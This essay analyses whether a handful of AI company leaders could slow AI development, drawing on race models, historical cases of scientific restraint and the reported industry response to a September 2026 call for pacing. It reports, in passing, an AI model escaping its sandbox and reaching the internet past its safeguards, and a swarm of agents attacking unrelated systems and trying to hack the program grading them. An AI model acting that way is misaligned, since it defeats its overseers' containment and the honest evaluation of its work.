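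The companies behind the leaders are also run by different people. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline in which all four 2026 models come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. If every frontier company in America decided to stop, that might therefore change who leads more than it changes the date of a singularity.

### The suppliers with no understudy

The companies that make the chips are much harder to replace than the ones that train the models. Nvidia is the best known of the chip companies but not the hardest to replace. Google gets around three quarters of its compute from chips it designed itself, and Anthropic runs many of its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Nvidia also depends on its customers. According to Epoch AI, four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

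But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their most advanced designs to the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns on those chips with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss. ASML took about two decades to turn the technology from a research project into a machine that factories could rely on.

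China shows what happens to a country that can't buy from these companies. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of its factories, so Huawei has to have its AI chips made with older equipment. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, partly by using foreign chips and partly by making good use of what they have. So losing access to a supplier can set a developer back badly without making it uncompetitive.

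Losing TSMC would be a far greater shock than losing OpenAI, because nearly every frontier company would stop receiving new chips at once. But the chips already in data centres would still work, and researchers could keep improving their methods. These suppliers could delay the singularity by years, but they have no comparable power to bring it about. They don't decide what anyone trains on their products, and none of them was founded to build AGI.

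### Newport's objection

Counting the people leading AI development assumes that their work is on a path to superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) denies this in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that "We have no idea how to create such machines." He isn't sure they are possible, and if they are, he thinks many key innovations are still missing and larger language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies hope their models will find those innovations, which Newport treats as Good's old story of self-improvement, a story that lets people discuss dramatic scenarios without technical details.

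Newport also objects to equating AI with language models. He argues that the systems that play games, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars owe very little to language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would hold back only one branch of AI research.

If he is right, the eleven voters at Anthropic and the executives who approve the data centres have much less power than one would expect from their budgets, because they can't choose to build a machine that nobody knows how to build. The people who matter most might be researchers with a different idea, whom nobody has counted yet.

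AI's achievements over the next three months make his confidence hard to share. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*; an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human help. In November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The line between language models and the rest of AI has also become less clear. OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, also in November, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised biology models.

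None of this proves that the companies can build a superintelligence. A computer can check a proof, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target. Success at such problems doesn't guarantee success at those whose answers are much harder to check, such as political judgements or ten-year plans. Nor has anyone shown that Good's loop of self-improvement can run without people, although Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this loop the core of its business plan.

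Newport is more convincing when he says that the companies don't know how to do it. This is a weaker obstacle than he implies, though, because developers have often found out how by trying. OpenAI's founders expected their breakthrough to come from programs competing in simulated worlds, but it came from predicting the next word. If some essential idea is still missing, anyone could come up with it. But if its advantage only shows at large scale, as the transformer's mostly did, the companies with the most compute would be most likely to notice it.

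## Whether the few can also choose not to build

Because one willing group is enough to build a technology, preventing it gets harder as more groups become able to build it. If n groups decide independently and each has a chance p of going ahead, then

chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each group independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five groups and 65 percent with ten, even though any particular group will probably abstain. The chance grows over time, because a group that has abstained can still decide to build later, and one such decision is enough. If five groups face the same choice every year, the chance that all of them are still abstaining after five years is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent.

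Groups rarely decide independently, however. If all five see the same evidence and reason alike, they may all build or all abstain, and the chance that anyone builds is 10 percent, as if there were only one group. Their expectations of one another also change each group's chance of building. If each group expects the others to build and its own chance rises to 30 percent, the chance that at least one builds is 83 percent. If each can see that the others are abstaining and its own chance falls to 2 percent, the chance that at least one builds is about 10 percent. In this example, the groups' beliefs about each other matter more than whether there are five or ten of them.

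### The most optimistic judge

Groups can go wrong in this way even if they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty imaginary countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Whoever has the most favourable opinion of the plan therefore decides for everyone, and that opinion is likely to be too favourable. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

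In their model, each agent estimates a project's true value, V, with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. If V is −1, meaning the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 percent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

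The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, because the member most pessimistic about the plan can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. An agreement not to build AGI would also need everyone's cooperation, so one company that underestimates the danger could refuse to sign and could also build AGI itself.

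Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share what they know, hold a vote, or allow for the unilateralist's curse in their own decisions. An agent who allows for it asks how good the project is likely to be, given that everybody else has decided against it. In one version of the model, the only agent able to act should go ahead if its estimate of the project's value is above zero, but one of two agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if its estimate is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out people who thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this problem, since people who think nobody should build AGI seldom start companies to build it.

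*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the curse doesn't affect agents who allow for it properly. This is true, but to do so they need a good idea of how many others face the same choice and how reliable everyone's judgement is. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much historical progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this objection, and reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have conformed too much for other reasons. The objection is strongest when mistakes are easy to undo, which was not the case when a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought they could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

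### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions. The teams' enmity e ranges from 0, if they don't care who succeeds, to 1, if they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The teams are assumed to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

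If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is simple:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Cutting a little safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

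| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

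In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, because they didn't know how hard AI was to build. By 2026 independent testers were ranking the leading models within days of their release. That is closer to the bottom row of the table, although companies still keep their unreleased models private.

No team in the model can decline to build. Even the most cautious team still builds an AI, but with complete safety. The results show how rivalry could make builders careless and why merging teams or building trust between them might help, but not whether rivals could agree to stop.

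### Szilard's secret

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret in 1939, when very few of them could have made it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that cause more reactions. He patented the idea in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how leading British physicists dismissed him. They were right that the mechanisms he then had in mind would not work.

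In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. This made a chain reaction possible if each split released enough neutrons. Only two groups were doing the experiment that could test whether it did, one with Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and one led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris. When Szilard first proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!", but he later agreed to accept a majority decision, and Columbia held back its papers. Prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr, who doubted it would work, and a group in Washington went along with it.

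Joliot refused because he believed in open science and worried that if others published first, he would lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also had little reason to think everyone would comply. The request came from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr, and Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard's first letter, describing his own work without mentioning secrecy. Then a news report wrongly suggested that the Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

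Even though only a few groups could do the experiment, one refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy. Joliot's choice depended on what he expected the others to do, and Szilard had not given him good evidence that they would keep quiet. Even if Joliot had agreed, secrecy might not have lasted long. Over the following months, researchers in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

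A second attempt to withhold fission research succeeded in the United States in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. Authors would eventually get credit as of their paper's original date. Because a few editors handled nearly all American physics papers, the committee could see almost every one on fission. Germany was also defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

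Columbia's physicists had by then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and they agreed not to publish. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by the researcher Katja Grace, more cautiously suggests that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it was far behind for other reasons too.

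The physicists who kept these results secret made it harder for Germany to build a bomb, but they continued their own research and did not give up on building one themselves. It is much easier to agree on secrecy that helps one side in a race than on a promise that nobody will build.

### The few who chose the bomb

Szilard was also one of the few people who tried to persuade governments to start. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939 after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped arrange. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that the committee's first grant was only $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000, while a single laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars for other war research.

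In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that the letter probably made little difference to when the bomb was built. In 1941 British scientists concluded that the United States could build one, and a British visitor convinced several leading Americans. Vannevar Bush, who ran the country's wartime research, then took control of the work and expanded it. Wellerstein considers Bush the most important person in starting the project, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a programme to make bombs. Bush and Roosevelt agreed to limit policy discussions to six people, including themselves.

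Those six needed many other people. *The Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at about 130,000 at its peak. Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2013) estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the war ended, assuming monthly turnover of around 17 percent. In principle, enough of them could have stopped the bomb by refusing to work on it. But most did not know what they were making, and anyone who left could be replaced.

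Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist to quit the atomic bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few of his colleagues asked whether they should continue, even though they knew that Japan couldn't build one. The project continued without him, and the first test took place in July 1945.

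Bostrom and colleagues credit Rotblat with setting off the British bomb project in 1939 by telling colleagues that a chain reaction might be possible. If so, Rotblat helped to start a bomb project but could not slow one down five years later. But their account probably exaggerates his role, since in Weart's account the physicist George Thomson warned the British government after reading the French results.

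Szilard could not stop the bomb's use either. In 1945 he circulated a petition against dropping it on Japan. The Nuclear Museum says the petition spread quickly among scientists at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, until the military halted it as a security risk. *The Scientists, the Statesmen and the Bomb* reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence. The reviewer isn't fully convinced that only the people who make a decision can reliably affect it, but accepts that outsiders need to understand the institutions they hope to influence.

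In September 1945 Bush warned President Truman that secrecy would not prevent an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and with help from spies inside the American project. This shows how quickly a determined rival can copy a weapon it knows is possible. American restraint might have delayed the Soviet bomb by years, because the attack on Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme. But a delay would have done little to reassure an American government that expected a Soviet bomb anyway.

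### Restraint in biology

Biologists have been better at holding back. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until scientists had discussed the dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for continuing. The leaders of the field had called for the pause themselves, whereas the request to Joliot had come from two refugees. Complying was also easy, because the pause delayed rival laboratories by the same number of months and nobody had to give up the technology.

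Restraint has lasted longer in germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers this technology a notable success for restraint. She thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement.

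He Jiankui's experiment also fits the formula, since many laboratories could have edited an embryo and one did. Others held back because the birth of two edited children did not force them to follow. Any competitive advantage would take at least a generation to appear, and Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about cloning. The rules failed to prevent the first case but have so far prevented widespread use. That may not be enough for superintelligence, because the first case could be decisive.

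The call not to create mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. But the group thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so the fact that nobody has made one is not yet evidence that the call has worked.

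### When restraint held

In these cases, restraint held best when few groups could go ahead, others could see what they were doing, the rewards for going ahead anyway were weak, and everyone shared the same fear. Szilard's plan failed in 1939 even though few groups could do the work, because Joliot couldn't be sure what his rivals would do and stood to lose credit and money. Breit's committee dealt with both problems, since it saw the papers and protected their authors' claims to priority. The rewards for ignoring the short pause on recombinant DNA research were small. Many laboratories could do germline editing, but edited children are hard to hide for long, and a scientist who produces them can expect disgrace rather than fame.

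The few also have to fear the technology itself. Physicists in 1940 feared Germany, which led them to keep their results secret and also to build the bomb. Microbiologists in 1974 feared what might escape from their own laboratories, and their experiments would have been no safer if a colleague had gone ahead with a dangerous one.

AI meets some of these conditions. It has few leading developers, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. Aguirre argues that this makes limits on AI enforceable. He proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run AI systems, with a standard way of counting it and security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones. This would make the work visible without anyone having to trust the companies. But the rewards for building AGI are very large, and much of the fear is of others building it, as it was when Altman and Musk founded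 OpenAI.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace thinks people give up on restraint too easily. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, and geoengineering. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some technologies develop slowly even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

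Grace's list shows that restraint is common, but it doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues' point about decisive technologies, since a country without strep A vaccines doesn't risk conquest by one that has them. Grace also lists nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation treaties have probably kept their number down, but several countries had the bomb before those treaties existed.

Her best argument is that AI may not be an arms race at all. In her simplified arms race, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything its rival has, which is worth ten. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side ten. A company's average payoffs become:

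| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company abstains | 0 | −10 |
| Company builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. If each expects the other to show restraint, neither has a reason to stop showing it, so communication could be enough to maintain that restraint.

How much this helps depends on the chance of catastrophe, d. With Grace's numbers, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 20d, so building alone is worthwhile only if d is below 45 percent. If the rival is already building, joining in is worthwhile as long as d is below 90 percent. She reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and at that level her game is still an arms race.

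She points out that the numbers are invented and that extinction is much worse than her figure of ten implies. Suppose the loss is L instead. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent then gains nothing from building alone once L is above 80, meaning that it considers extinction more than eight times as bad as losing everything to its rival. Many people would say it is that bad. A large L can therefore keep a company from starting a race, but if the rival is going to build anyway, L makes no difference to the company's choice, because in this model abstaining no longer prevents the catastrophe.

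A company that can't stop its rival might still be able to make the rival safer. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the value of its safety work also goes to the other side. In one example, the company does best by putting everything into safety, even when its rival puts everything into speed. This result depends on the rival using the research. In a later essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) adds that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race, which a country can win, because the winner may be the AI itself.

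In her 2022 essay, Grace also answers several critics. The writer Scott Alexander worried that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the reckless ones to finish first. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because voters and businesses like new technology, and thought the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace replies that many of those researchers already consider AI dangerous, so asking for caution is not an attack on them. She also thinks regulators need not understand AI well to slow it down, since clumsy rules often slow things down. That is plausible, but clumsy rules in one country could have the effect Alexander fears.

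Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence. Yudkowsky, who by then wanted nobody to build superintelligence, thought this would not be enough. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five more organisations to be able to build superintelligence within two years of the first, and thought that only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software could keep someone from eventually building it.

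The two disagree more about how much a delay would help than about the ten leaders. Grace accepts that a huge effort might delay AGI by only a couple of years, though she suspects that public distaste and regulation could delay it longer. She thinks two years could still matter a great deal, because safety research would continue and relations between governments or public opinion might change enough to make a longer delay possible. She cites February 2020, when people changed their minds about the coronavirus within weeks. If she is right, a few leaders who can only postpone AGI might give governments time to restrain the companies that would otherwise take their place, which the leaders can't do themselves.

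## The September 2026 call to slow down and what followed

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and several of his main rivals agreed within hours. In the months that followed, the people who run the frontier companies had a good opportunity to show whether they could hold AI back as well as push it ahead.

The idea of a slowdown predated Amodei's call for everyone to slow down, and at least one company had already done so on its own. In June, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months working out with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.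 A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September asked the frontier companies to negotiate a joint "pacing framework" that outsiders could verify.

### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might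 be able to take over the entire internet.

He did not ask anyone to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He asked different things of different people:

- Every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever the others did.
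- Frontier companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

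Only the promise about evaluators was unconditional. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises. In 1939, Joliot had no way of knowing whether other scientists were keeping theirs.

Amodei thought the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

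Amodei wanted to negotiate with China without giving up the American lead. He argued that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the aim as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

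### Who agreed and who objected

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed within hours (Parekh, 2026, in the industry newsletter *AI*). In a longer statement, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). The agreement was remarkable because these men had spent a decade competing, partly out of distrust for one another, but it committed them to little, since nobody had yet said how much slower the industry should go.

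Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed with the call to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported on 13 September that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. He was right about each company's own plans. No law obliged Anthropic to train its next model by a particular date, and it later postponed one without needing anyone's permission. But Amodei wanted a slowdown that would also bind his rivals, which no company could impose on the others. Sacks's point is stronger against the companies as a group. If five chief executives all say they want to go slower and then don't, they ought to explain what is stopping them.

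Amodei's explanation was partly about China, and critics attacked it from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would help the rival it was supposed to contain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how large the lead would have to be, in which abilities, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This is a fair question, since Amodei had just warned that companies might lose control of their own models.

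Other critics suspected commercial motives. Some had already seen the June announcement as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. By September Anthropic was a few weeks from filing to go public. A slowdown that applies to everyone suits whoever is ahead, and Amodei recommended coordination as a way to gain time without losing "commercial advantage".

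But the rules he later proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would fully bind Anthropic and exempt smaller rivals, which would be an odd choice if he wanted to shut out competitors. Even if he did have a commercial motive, the industry could still have slowed down, since companies can sustain restraint more easily when it is profitable.

### Staff who can leave

Executives need researchers to train a model, and researchers can refuse. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned a few days before Amodei's essay appeared and decided to leave the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to resign too in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

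One resignation barely reduces the labour available to a company with thousands of applicants. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't delay the bomb. But Coxon's resignation attracted a lot of attention, and Amodei published his call within days. He didn't cite the resignation as a reason, though, and he already had a strong reason after the incident with the swarm.

Whether a mass departure would slow AI depends on who leaves. If only the people who test models for danger left, the companies might build at the same speed with less care, but they would have to replace the people who design and run the training if those people left too. The two groups overlap, since at least some of the people who would be hardest to replace could also do the safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the months before December, Anthropic moved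 dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

The staff may not keep this power for long. If AI progress is speeding up because AI systems do more of the research, as Amodei says, a company will find it easier each year to carry on without employees who object.

A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, Coxon spoke at the company's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

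### What the companies delayed

Anthropic had already removed from its safety policy, in February 2026, a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Its reason, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), follows the same logic as the race models, which is that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

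On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down alone after all, and had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the models' alignment and make their parameters harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

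Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so either the pause was very new or it didn't cover that model.

The company also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

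The effect of such a rule depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose that every 90 days a company trains a model that advances the frontier. A 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research 16 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait 67 percent of the time. With a 90-day wait, the researchers would always be using the previous model. Even then, they would lose only the newest model's improvement over the previous one, which might be small. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a first step, which seems about right.

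According to Parekh, Amodei describes all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore abandon them as easily as it abandoned its earlier promise.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI delayed training after something had gone wrong, but the date of its delay is less clear. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Heath had reported a similar pause, for a similar reason, in August, so the two accounts may describe the same episode. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, adds that OpenAI was slowing its releases.

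Altman's public position became stricter during the autumn. In early November he told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that people will stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which companies could raise as safety measures improved. But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked sarcastically that it was a pity nobody could do something about the pace. This is a little unfair to Altman, whose company had delayed training, but the limits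 were still only a proposal.

Google DeepMind seems to have taken the opposite approach. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced his delay, it credited a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process he wanted to limit.

The main agreement of the autumn was a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

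### What the companies released

The companies kept releasing models throughout October and November:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its parameters published on 4 November |
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users only |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
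| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

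The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also rose quickly. Epoch AI calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would have taken a little over four months at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI judged that the new score beat the trend. On 17 November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

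That tie suggests how little one company can do alone. If a company would have reached some level of ability before anyone else, and it then holds back,

delay to the frontier = the smaller of its own delay and its lead over the next company.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within eight days. With a lead that short, a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone the best publicly available model by eight days, and OpenAI would be ahead for the rest of the six weeks. According to Constantin, Amodei made much the same point when he called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies seldom lead by more than a few months. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's position, but it is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that he thought would make a real difference to safety.

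The calculation assumes that nobody responds. The effect could be much larger if Anthropic's example persuades others to wait. Amodei's whole strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on rivals copying good practices. OpenAI published its proposal for limits within hours of his announcement, but a company can write a proposal without delaying anything.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. There had been rumours that weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so it is hard to know how much of the rise was due to the delay. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim by some executives that shareholders would never tolerate a pause.

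### What evidence would show a slowdown

Companies could have slowed down and still released the models they did in October. They finish the main training of a model well before they release it, so those models probably owed most of their ability to decisions made before Amodei's call. Anthropic did postpone a training run that would otherwise have begun in November, but the delay could not have affected any model available by early December.

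The index is also too coarse to show a six-week delay. At 14 points a year, it rises about 1.6 points in that time, much less than the five-point jump to Fable 5.2.

The earlier trend is also the wrong comparison. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast" even if companies held back, because AI was speeding up its own development. If self-improvement would have raised the trend from 14 points a year to 28, but restraint kept it to 20, the companies would have given up more than a quarter of the progress they could have made, and the chart would still show them accelerating.

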